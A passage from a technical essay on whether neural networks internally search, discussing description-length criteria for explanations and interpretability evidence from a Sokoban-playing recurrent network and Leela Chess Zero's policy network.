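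The logic of He and colleagues' certificates suggests that showing that a network searches will usually be easier than showing that it doesn't. The first requires finding one part that compares predicted outcomes and affects the choice, while the second requires ruling out every such part within a stated class. The positive claim still depends on limiting how complicated the translation between network and algorithm may be, because without a limit a search could be found in any network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in a translation for a better fit.

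## Can the shortest description decide?

Sutter and colleagues proved that an investigator can align any algorithm with any network that solves the same task, given a complicated enough translation between them. One remedy is to count the translation's length as well as the algorithm's, which penalizes a translation that computes the answers itself.

The minimum description length principle makes this idea precise. Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. Given some data D, an investigator who follows the principle chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

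L(H) + L(D given H).

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the length of the extra information needed to reconstruct the data exactly from the hypothesis. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities to outcomes, L(D given H) is −log₂ P(D given H) bits, so an outcome that H makes certain adds no bits and one that H gives probability one half adds one bit. A vague hypothesis has a small L(H) but a large L(D given H), because many corrections are needed to recover the data. Memorising the data in the hypothesis reduces L(D given H) to zero but makes L(H) as large as the length of the data.

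### Counting bits in the ring

Suppose the data are the correct directions in every situation of the ring. Without any hypothesis, listing them takes one bit per situation, or 180 bits for six cells. The heuristic "go the shorter way round" gets 126 of the 180 right, and an efficient list of corrections would take about 159 bits. That saves 21 bits, but in most languages writing down the heuristic would take more than that. In a ring of 20 cells the same heuristic would save about 1,280 bits, so including it would probably shorten the description.

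The table of answers is simply the full list, so it needs one bit for each of its n²(n − 1) rows. The spreading signal and the geometric rule hardly grow at all, because one program works for every ring once someone fills in n. Let a and g be the numbers of the agent's and the goal's cells, and let w be the cell whose clockwise edge the wall blocks. The geometric rule is then

go clockwise if (w − a) mod n ≥ (g − a) mod n,

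where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. In the programming language Python this condition takes 16 characters, or 128 bits at 8 bits per character. A straightforward Python program for the signal takes about 150 characters.

| Procedure | Bits for 6 cells | Bits for 20 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 180 | 7,600 |
| Spreading signal | about 1,200 | about 1,200 |
| Geometric rule | about 130 | about 130 |

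These are the lengths of particular programs, and shorter ones may exist. With six cells, the table is much shorter than the signal program. The table becomes the longest of the three at about 11 cells, and the gap then widens quickly. A compressed table wouldn't be a separate explanation, because it would have to contain a procedure for generating the entries.

Description length therefore rules out the table for any large ring. In Python, the geometric rule is also about 1,000 bits shorter than the signal. It would be shorter even if the network really spread a signal, because the data contain only the network's answers.

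### Outputs or internal activity

The result changes if the data include what happens inside the network. The four-layer network holds 24 signal values for each of the 36 combinations of goal and wall, or 864 in all. Each value is 0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or 1/16, so a plain list takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits per value and about 2,200 bits in total. The signal program computes all of these values, so it needs no list. Adding the list to the geometric rule, which doesn't produce them, brings its total to about 2,400 bits, compared with 1,200 for the signal program. For a network of the same design on a ring of 20 cells, the list would exceed 600,000 bits. A better code could shorten the list, but the obvious way to do so is to use the signal procedure, which states how each value follows from its neighbours.

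This measure also counts against the elaborate translations in Sutter and colleagues' proof, because they lengthen the description. An investigator who described a network that looks up its answers as one that spreads a signal would have to write down the signal procedure, the table, and a translation that connects them, which would be longer than the table alone.

Description length is less useful for choosing between the two descriptions of the four-layer network, because both can be made about equally short. Listing the 24 detectors one by one takes much longer than describing one update and saying that it repeats four times. But the detectors can also be described together as "for every layer k and cell i, a detector for a goal within k open steps of cell i", which is about as short as the loop. If the weights differed from layer to layer, both descriptions would need to list the exceptions.

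### Charging for running time

Description length doesn't include how long a procedure takes to run, and search is often short to describe but slow to run. A common correction, due to Leonid Levin, adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time, so doubling the time adds one bit. The signal takes 4 rounds of 6 cell updates in the small ring (24 updates) and 18 rounds of 20 in the larger one (360 updates), which adds 4.6 and 8.5 bits. Even if the table and the geometric rule took no time to run, the correction would shift the comparison by fewer than nine bits.

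A harsher penalty adds the running time itself. This adds 360 bits for the signal in a ring of 20 cells and 9,800 in a ring of 100, several times the length of its program, although the table for 100 cells would take 990,000 bits. So the choice of penalty can matter a great deal, and nothing about the network determines it. Neither penalty helps choose between "rounds of inference" and "detectors", because the network performs the same arithmetic under both descriptions.

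### The choice of language

There is no special reason to use Python. Someone who simulates spreading fires or epidemics might use a language with a built-in command for "spread from this cell across open edges". In that language, the signal procedure takes only a few symbols and might be shorter than the geometric rule.

The invariance theorem limits how much the language can matter. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

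|L_A(x) − L_B(x)| ≤ c,

where L means the length of the shortest description. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other, so it doesn't depend on x. This is enough to reject the table in any fixed language once the ring is large enough. It isn't enough to choose between the signal and the geometric rule when the data are the outputs, because the difference between their lengths doesn't grow with the ring.

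Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that one could invent a language in which a favourite hypothesis is the single symbol "0". Most people would call such a language unreasonable, but how to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. The choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates, provided the hypotheses predict different things. If two hypotheses both fit every observation perfectly, more observations of the same kind don't change the difference in their description lengths.

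### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used a closely related method to ask whether a system is better described as pursuing a goal or as reacting to its surroundings. In their test, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" chooses each move from its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by the best route, with occasional mistakes. For each kind of system, they averaged over all the possible systems of that kind to get the probability of the observed moves. The table converts their results to bits, and the smaller number indicates the better description.

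| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 93 | 44 |
| The same, if agents can't change goals | 93 | 133 |

The last two rows describe the same path. It looks like an agent's path if the definition of an agent allows for changes of mind, and like a device's if it doesn't. The verdict depends on assumptions the observer made before seeing any moves. Orseau and colleagues intend this, and they call the result a subjective probability.

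The answer also depends on whether the planning method counts toward the description's length. The agent description names a balloon, but the method for finding a route is part of the framework and adds nothing to the count. Orseau and colleagues warn that if devices were penalised for running time and agents were not penalised for planning, everything might look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty for an agent's goals to compensate. Without a penalty for time, the agent description can be shorter by only a limited amount. A general-purpose language can express an interpreter that turns any goal into behaviour, so the shortest device description is never longer than the agent description plus the interpreter.

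The method is a formal counterpart of Dennett's intentional stance and has the same limitation. Even if it clearly classified a system as an agent, that wouldn't show that the system searches. Orseau and colleagues' own example is AlphaGo's policy network playing without tree search. Describing the network as wanting to win at Go takes far less space than listing its weights.

### Separating a planner from its goal

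Someone who calls a network a search process usually wants to know what it is searching for. Finding out means dividing its behaviour into a planner and a goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the shortest description doesn't reliably give the right division. They were studying how an AI system might infer people's preferences from their actions, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

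Let π be a policy, which assigns an action to every state. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so a pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. At least three absurd pairs always do:

- The planner ignores the reward and returns π regardless, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for every other action.
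- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for every other action.

All three absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible explanation. Running a pair's planner on its reward recovers π, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be much shorter than π itself. A short program can build each of the three from π. In the first pair the planner contains the whole policy, and in the other two the reward does. This is much like the model–inference ambiguity, where the same content can be assigned to either part.

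We also can't use brevity to distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite. If we replace any sensible pair (p, R) with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, together with the reward −R, the behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly any longer. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they do not prove, that the description of a person that most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each human bias is in each situation. Penalising running time as well wouldn't favour the sensible pairs, because the absurd ones can run almost as fast as the policy.

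These results assume that the investigator sees only the policy. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. An investigator who saw her algorithm could tell which, provided that the quantities in it represent what they seem to represent.

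In the same way, data about internal activity would count against the absurd pairs as explanations of a network that spreads a signal, because none of them accounts for the values that pass from cell to cell. The reversed pair is harder to exclude, since picking the larger of two signals is the same operation as picking the smaller of their negatives. This does not affect whether the network searches, because it compares two options in either case. It would matter to anyone who wanted to extract the goal and give it to a different planner. An ordinary planner given the reversed reward would move away from the goal.

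### Two explanations of equal length

A different kind of tie arises when a network contains the same mechanism twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the smallest possible case. Two internal units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation here is a set of units to keep, with all others fixed at 0. Keeping only A reproduces every output, and so does keeping only B. These are the two shortest explanations that work, and swapping the names A and B turns one into the other while leaving the network unchanged. A preference for simplicity therefore can't break the tie unless it already treats A and B differently.

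An experiment can test these explanations further. If the input is 0 and an experimenter sets A to 1, the network's output becomes 1. The explanation that keeps only B predicts 0, and the explanation that keeps only A fails in the same way when the experimenter changes B instead. Only the explanation that contains both units predicts both results correctly. The shorter explanations were therefore incomplete as well as tied, and better evidence favoured the longer one.

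The two tied explanations differ only in location, so the tie matters little for the question of search. A pathway that compares plans and one that recognises familiar situations would differ in more than location. The danger there is that the principle would favour whichever pathway was shorter to describe if no experiment in the data revealed the other.

### Researchers who look for short descriptions

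Interpretability researchers already use description length to decide how finely to divide up a network. Many of them use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers usually train these to use as few features at a time as possible. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argued that they should minimise description length instead. If k features are active out of a dictionary of M, and each strength takes b bits, the description needs at most about

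k × (b + log₂ M) bits,

because it has to identify the active features as well as give their strengths.

For one layer of the language model GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65 of its 25,000 features active and 7 bits for the strength of each, which gives 1,405 bits per word fragment. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 fragments, with only one entry active at a time. They put this at 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006; they seem to have multiplied two terms that the formula adds. The autoencoder still has the shortest code, though the comparison slightly favors it because it reproduces the activations only approximately. None of these figures includes the size of the dictionary. With one entry per text, the dictionary would be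 astronomically large, for the same reason the table for the ring grows so quickly.

On images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used features that looked like pen strokes. Autoencoders with fewer active features learned something close to whole memorised digits, while those with more active features learned small fragments. Minimising description length can also discourage needless splitting of features. Suppose two features are each present half the time, independently. Describing both takes 2 bits. Adding a dictionary entry for "both at once" lowers the average number of active entries from 1 to 0.75, but lengthens the description to about 2.4 bits when each entry is coded separately.

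Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to a network's weights in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They note that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network can be perfectly accurate and still be needlessly long. Their method splits the weights into components, trained so that they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed for any one input, and each is as simple as possible. They tested it on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons and one whose mechanisms were spread over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

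The method required too many computing resources for larger networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced this requirement by breaking each weight matrix into simple pieces, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. Researchers can later combine these pieces into full components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the newer method also replaced a fixed limit on the number of active components with a learned estimate of how much each one matters for a given input.

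Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They required the model to keep its behaviour when they switched off any combination of supposedly unneeded pieces, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. They could interpret most of the pieces and used them to edit by hand how the model predicts words about emotions. They assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and they say one must first accept that realistic networks contain such mechanisms at all.

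The length of a proof can also measure how much an explanation helps to prove something about a network. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues wrote computer-assisted proofs that small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list reach at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every possible input gives the tightest guarantee but the longest proof. Shorter proofs relied on understanding the mechanism, and the guarantees were tighter when that understanding was more faithful to the network. Small errors with no pattern remained an obstacle, because a short proof has to assume the worst case for each, and together these assumptions weaken the guarantee.

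This work has not yet applied any of these methods to a network that anyone claims is searching. The subjects were toy networks, digit images, modest language models, number-comparing transformers and a triangle on a grid. Parameter decomposition seems the most promising method for a Sokoban or chess network. A bag of heuristics should split into many components, each needed only occasionally, while a search that repeats the same steps on every input might appear as a few components that are nearly always needed. Finding the second pattern would suggest search but not prove it, since a few general heuristics could also produce it.

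### Short, understandable and learned

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that explanations are a special kind of compression, the kind that helps people understand. They give the example of a compressed computer file, which is short but rarely helps anyone who reads it understand what it contains. They therefore want an explanation of a network to be more than brief. It should also describe causes inside the network, make claims that could turn out to be false, and match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues had similarly asked that people be able to understand each feature separately, without tracking how it interacts with thousands of others.

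The requirement that an explanation match the network's intermediate steps matters most in the dispute about search. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires that the activations at each layer closely match those the explanation predicts. The geometric rule is behaviourally faithful to the four-layer ring network but not explanatorily faithful. This second standard means the data must include internal activity, and it is still difficult to choose how to translate activations into the explanation's terms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts such virtues as reasonable ways to narrow the set of explanations, though not always to one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that their project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they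 generalise.

A network that can be described briefly is not necessarily a simple network, though people who argue from simplicity sometimes confuse the two. An observer summarises a network that already exists, whereas whether training tends to produce simple networks is a question about gradient descent. Any such tendency would depend on what is simple for the network's architecture, where the simple operations are weighted sums rather than Python commands. For the language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, the shortest description of their correct answers to addition problems is "add the two numbers", but the models got those answers from hundreds of overlapping numerical rules. A brief account of a network's good moves as the result of search could be wrong about its mechanism in the same way, unless training favours compact search, as one argument about mesa-optimizers supposes.

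## Evidence from a Sokoban-playing network

Researchers have described one network, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, in enough detail to compare its good moves with the mechanism that produces them. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Any player that does well on many unfamiliar levels must therefore take later moves into account somehow.

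### The network and its training

The standard levels have a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The network is called DRC(3,3), short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM with three layers and three updates per move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board.

At each update, a layer computes a square's new values from the earlier values on that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. The three layers run in order, three times per move, which makes nine rounds of computation before each move. The activations then carry over to the next move. A shortcut feeds averages and maxima over the whole board into later rounds, so information can also travel between distant squares without passing through every square in between. A final block of ordinary layers turns the grids into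 a move. It also estimates future reward, but that estimate is used only in training.

The designers gave the network no simulator of the game and no planning procedure. It learned from reward alone. In the most studied version, it lost 0.1 points for every step, gained 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, lost 1 for each one it pushed off, and gained 10 for finishing the level.

### More computation before the first move

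Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more computing time. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the test levels in the easiest set, while three networks with built-in planning structures solved between 56% and 84%. But a large conventional network without recurrence solved 96%, so a high score alone is weak evidence of planning.

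Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation by making trained networks take no action for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same while the networks' activations kept changing. The solve rate on levels of medium difficulty rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose layers were not arranged as grids, didn't improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six idle moves. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. In levels where placing the first box can block the rest, the network normally pushed that box onto a target about four moves too early, and the idle moves prevented the mistake.

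The network also delays on its own, sometimes walking in a circle before a push that it can't undo. Its internal plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers added a small reward during training for standing still, the network spent more of the delay standing still and less of it walking, but the total delay stayed the same. The delay therefore seems useful because it gives the network time to compute, not because of where the player walks. That alone doesn't show whether the network is searching or running heuristics.

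### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC(3,3) network they had trained. They guessed that a planner in this game would track two things for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Because both depend on future moves, the researchers could label the squares only after the network had finished playing.

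The researchers trained linear probes to read the labels from the activations. The probe for one square received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds at that square. It had just 160 adjustable weights, which gave it little capacity to work out a route by itself. Baseline probes, which received the visible contents of the board instead of the activations, did far worse. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input improved the baseline probes a great deal but hardly improved the probes on activations. The network had apparently already gathered the relevant information from elsewhere on the board and stored it at the square it concerned.

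If you draw each decoded direction as an arrow, the arrows usually link up into paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched some of these paths grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In one level, the network replaced an obvious short route with a longer one that worked. In another, it changed which box would go to which target. From examples like these, they concluded that the algorithm resembles a parallel bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem towards the middle.

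Across 1,000 levels, Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra updates. The arrows became more accurate with more updates, which they interpret as the plan improving. But accuracy here means agreement with what the network later did, so it would also rise if the network settled on a bad plan and followed it. The higher solve rate after idle moves makes that unlikely to be the full explanation.

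A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the arrows. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar size.

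| Route and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors gave very uneven results from one trial to the next, so the sizes of the gaps are rough, but in every layer the probe's vectors worked much more often. The arrows do influence behaviour. After an intervention the decoded plan also changed on squares that the researchers had not touched, as one would expect if the network had built a new route around the blocked one. (They changed the route and left the goal alone, a difference that matters for retargeting.)

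Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used these findings to test AI research agents. They gave a group of agents a trained network and asked whether such networks form internal plans, but withheld the published results and internet access. They had divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33, or 75.8%. The agents recovered nearly everything about probing but only about 60% of the findings on interventions, and they did not find that the network plans from both ends.

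This modestly supports the probing results, because other investigators reached them again by studying the network itself. The support isn't fully independent, since Chung worked on both papers and the agents' underlying models may have seen the original paper in training. The agents' failure to find the bidirectional planning isn't evidence against it, because Du and Chung were measuring how well agents do research, and they report that the agents generally struggled to turn a probe into a deeper explanation of a mechanism.

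### A plan without a search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues accepted that the network forms a plan but concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. Their probe for box movements predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and changing the activations it read changed the network's pushes. They defined search much as above, but allowed partial plans as candidates. They found no sign of two plans at the same time, and a probe for the value of each plan failed.

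A further reason they gave was that the benefit of idle moves didn't track the number of positions examined by the route-finding algorithm A*, which is much higher in some levels than in others. This counts against a search that examines positions one by one. It is weaker evidence against a process that extends every route at once, because such a process would need more time for longer routes, not for more of them. That kind of process fits well with the finding that idle moves helped most on levels with long solutions.

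In 2025, a largely overlapping team re-examined the same trained network and reached the opposite conclusion. This time they read the channels and weights directly instead of training probes. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as path channels, which hold the planned movements of boxes or the player, or combine several directions. Most of the other 37 hold the next move, mark the targets or have no meaning the researchers could identify.

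Each path channel corresponds to a direction, so a high number on a square in a "down" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will go down. Suppose a box has to go two squares down and then two right to reach its target. The "down" channel is active on the box's starting square and the one below it, and the "right" channel is active on the corner square and the one after it. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps, so the network can store two different pushes for one square when two boxes have to pass through it at different times.

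### How a route grows, retreats and wins

The network builds a route in stages, and the researchers could trace most of them to particular weights.

The weights that read the board produce the first activity, next to boxes, targets and the player. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, then lengthen each fragment one square at a time. In the example above, the "down" fragment grows away from the box while the "right" fragment grows backwards from the target, until they meet at the corner. Separate kernels handle going straight and turning, and the straight ones are stronger, so a route keeps its direction until something stops it.

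Walls and targets stop a route from growing by adding negative values to the path channels. The kernels that spread activity along a route also spread these negative values, so a dead end weakens the squares that led to it. In a 20 by 20 level that the researchers examined, a route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, reached a wall, turned and hit another wall. Negative activity from the second wall spread back and weakened the route. A different branch then grew from the junction and joined the route coming from the box.

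The researchers tested this explanation by making the negative values at the dead end positive. The network then planned its route straight through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, on squares where a planned step had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive kept the step from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as avoiding pushes that would trap a box.

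When two routes remain, a winner-takes-all mechanism selects between them on the squares where they disagree. Each short-term channel for boxes suppresses the channels for other directions on the same square, so a small advantage quickly becomes decisive. In a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other starting right, both were present at first. The route that started down won because the "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more strongly than the "right" channel, although nothing in the rules of Sokoban favours going down. When the suppressing connections were cut, both routes remained.

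The player's channels copy the winning pushes, shifted one square because the player has to stand behind the box, and add a route to that square. A few more channels pick out the step at the player's current position, and the last layers turn that step into a move.

### How much of the play depends on these channels

To test whether the path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased their memory. At each step they set a channel's previous values to zero and let the network recompute them from the board and the other channels, so the channel couldn't retain a plan from one step to the next. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Since erasing more channels should do more damage anyway, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random. This cut the solve rate by 41.3%, still far more than 10.5%,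 which clearly supports their classification. The other channels evidently do something too, although 21 of them have no known meaning.

In another test they changed activations to make the network take a different action from the one it was about to take.

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, signal copied to the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, signal at the player's square | 98.9% |
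| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for player movement | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning, because they belong to channels that only pass on a decision already computed in other channels. The path channels scored much higher than the probe for the player, but less than four points higher for boxes, which is within the margins of error. The researchers think the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They also think the player's channels score lower than the boxes' channels because the test included cases where the player is pushing a box, and the player's channels don't matter in those cases.

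A good account of a mechanism should also explain its failures. On boards much larger than those in training, the activity in a path fades after 10 to 15 squares, so a fragment from the box never meets one from the target. Taufeeque and colleagues expected stronger weights to carry the activity further, so they multiplied the weights that update the channels by a constant. The network then solved a 40 by 40 level on which it had failed. The constant is 1.4 in the paper's main text, but according to the appendix, 1.2 solved the level and 1.4 left the network stuck in a loop with chaotic activity, so 1.2 is probably right. Multiplying by 1.2 also let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 before.

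The prediction was good, but the intervention was less precise than it sounds. It strengthened all the weights that maintain the channels, and strengthening only the path channels' weights worked less well. The experiment also used a small probe in place of the network's last layers, which accept only boards of the original size.

The main mechanisms recur across training runs. The researchers found long-term and short-term path channels and extension kernels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting weights, and most of these networks also had clear winner-takes-all connections. But all five networks apply the same weights to every square at every update. This makes it easy for them to express a compact rule that spreads across a board, and training did not have to discover the repetition. The researchers acknowledge that a network of another type might learn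 to play Sokoban quite differently. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, though nobody has traced its weights in the same detail.

### Does a path have a value?

The most contentious part of the 2025 account is its explanation of how the network evaluates plans. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the path channels to a Q function, which in reinforcement learning gives the expected future reward of taking an action in a given situation. Targets produce positive activity and obstacles produce negative activity. Both spread along the paths, and the network chooses the action with the highest number. On this view, the earlier team's probe failed to find a separate value for each plan because the same numbers represent both the plan and its value.

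The comparison holds only in part. A Q function for the training reward would give a long route a lower value, but the path channels don't. The researchers showed this with a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already drawn. Both routes reached the target, and the longer one won because its activity was stronger when it arrived. When they left three squares of the long route undrawn and two of the short one, the short route won.

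In ordinary play both routes start with no activation, so the shorter one usually wins because of timing. In the ring of six cells, by contrast, the strength of the signal shows how far away the goal is. Here the activations show which route is ahead, but they don't measure how many moves either would take.

The network may still represent length elsewhere. Its estimate of future reward has to reflect the number of steps left, and the researchers think the network probably computes this by counting the active squares in the path channels. But it doesn't use that estimate to choose moves.

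### Two readings of one mechanism

These results support two descriptions. On the search reading, the network runs a bidirectional search with pruning. It extends possible routes from both ends, withdraws those that fail and selects among the rest. On the spreading reading, the network applies one local rule to every square, under which activity continues in the same direction, turns if blocked, becomes negative at a wall and suppresses weaker directions. On this second reading, the network has no list of plans, and a route is only a pattern that an observer sees when the arrows line up.

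The definition of planning that Bush and colleagues proposed gives three conditions to compare them on.

| Condition | Search reading | Spreading reading |
|---|---|---|
| Forms sequences of possible future actions | Yes, several partial routes at once | Yes, though only as arrows that link up |
| Evaluates them by predicting their consequences | Yes, by rejecting blocked routes and choosing the strongest | Partly: it detects blocked routes but doesn't score their cost |
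| Lets them influence what it does | Yes | Yes |

Evaluation is the only condition in dispute. The extension kernels reflect where a push would move a box, and the negative values reflect that a wall would stop it. Bush and colleagues require a prediction of consequences by any method, and this seems to count. If evaluation must also measure how good each outcome is, and not just whether the route works, the condition is arguably only half met.

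The two readings agree about every experiment described here, since they describe the same channels and weights.

Bolder versions of each reading do make different predictions, and the experiments count against both. If the network compared the lengths of finished routes, the route of 7 squares should have beaten the route of 13 when both needed two more squares. If it held a single plan and kept improving it, as the 2024 paper thought possible, then removing the competition should not have left two routes side by side. What survives is a process that develops several options, discards the ones that fail and picks one of the rest, largely by speed and strength. By the definition of search used here, that is search with a crude form of evaluation. (Whether it is enough to make the network a mesa-optimizer depends on what that term requires.)

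People could still reasonably disagree about whether the network searches when it solves whole levels. The account explains how one box gets a route, but Sokoban is often hard because four boxes get in one another's way. The network sometimes moves one box part of the way, turns to another and comes back, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how or when it switches. They also can't explain why a small change to an obstacle, or moving the player by one square, sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. A network that searched over complete solutions would give up the best route for one box if it trapped another, whereas a network that found a route for each box separately would need special rules to notice the trap. The researchers mention heuristics for avoiding such traps but have not traced them, so an experiment on levels where two boxes need the same space could still distinguish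 the two possibilities.

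## Evidence from chess networks

Unlike the Sokoban network, the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero (Leela) learned to rank moves by training on the results of tree searches.

### Trained on the conclusions of a search

Leela's network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. It also estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The full program uses both outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, the search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

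Q + cP√T / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the positions reached through the move, P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of visits to it, T is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a number that grows slowly. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the averages along the path. A move that keeps doing well gets more visits. In competition, the program plays the most visited move after searching.

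Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that these visit counts are also the training target for the network's move probabilities. If 600 of 800 visits went to a knight sacrifice, for example, training would push the network's probability for that move towards 75%. The network thus learns to output in one forward pass what the search produced after many evaluations, which is amortised inference. As with the searchless chess transformer, knowing the training target doesn't settle how the network reaches its answers.

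The version that most researchers have studied is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 attention heads each. It keeps a list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and the attention heads move information between squares. The score of a move depends directly on the final activations at only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

### A follow-up move inside the network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved. In one of the puzzles they used to test this, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the follow-up, and h4 is its landing square.

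The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network gave any of the player's moves in that line a probability above 10%, and kept only those in which the full network gave each of these moves at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was one follow-up to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

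For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They then copied the activations at one square from the changed position into a run on the original position. They measured how much this changed the log odds of the winning move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

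| Experiment | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Replace activations at the follow-up's landing square, layer 10 | Log odds fall by 1.88 on average | 0.55 for the most influential other square |
| Cut one attention link, from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's | Log odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Much smaller effect from cutting the same head's other 4,095 links together |
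| Cut links out of the follow-up's landing square, in heads for the piece that moves there | Log odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Little effect from heads for other pieces |
| Read the follow-up's landing square with a probe | 92% accuracy | 15% on a network with random weights |

A fall of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50% to 13%. The comparison in that row excludes the altered square and the first move's landing square, because both would matter on any account of how the network works.

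The single link belongs to an attention head called L12H12, which often carries information from the follow-up's landing square back to the first move's. Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves, and Jenner and colleagues found 22 of these for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They cut only the links that would show what the piece could do after landing, and left intact the link that represents the follow-up itself. The puzzles in this experiment had winning lines that continue beyond the follow-up.

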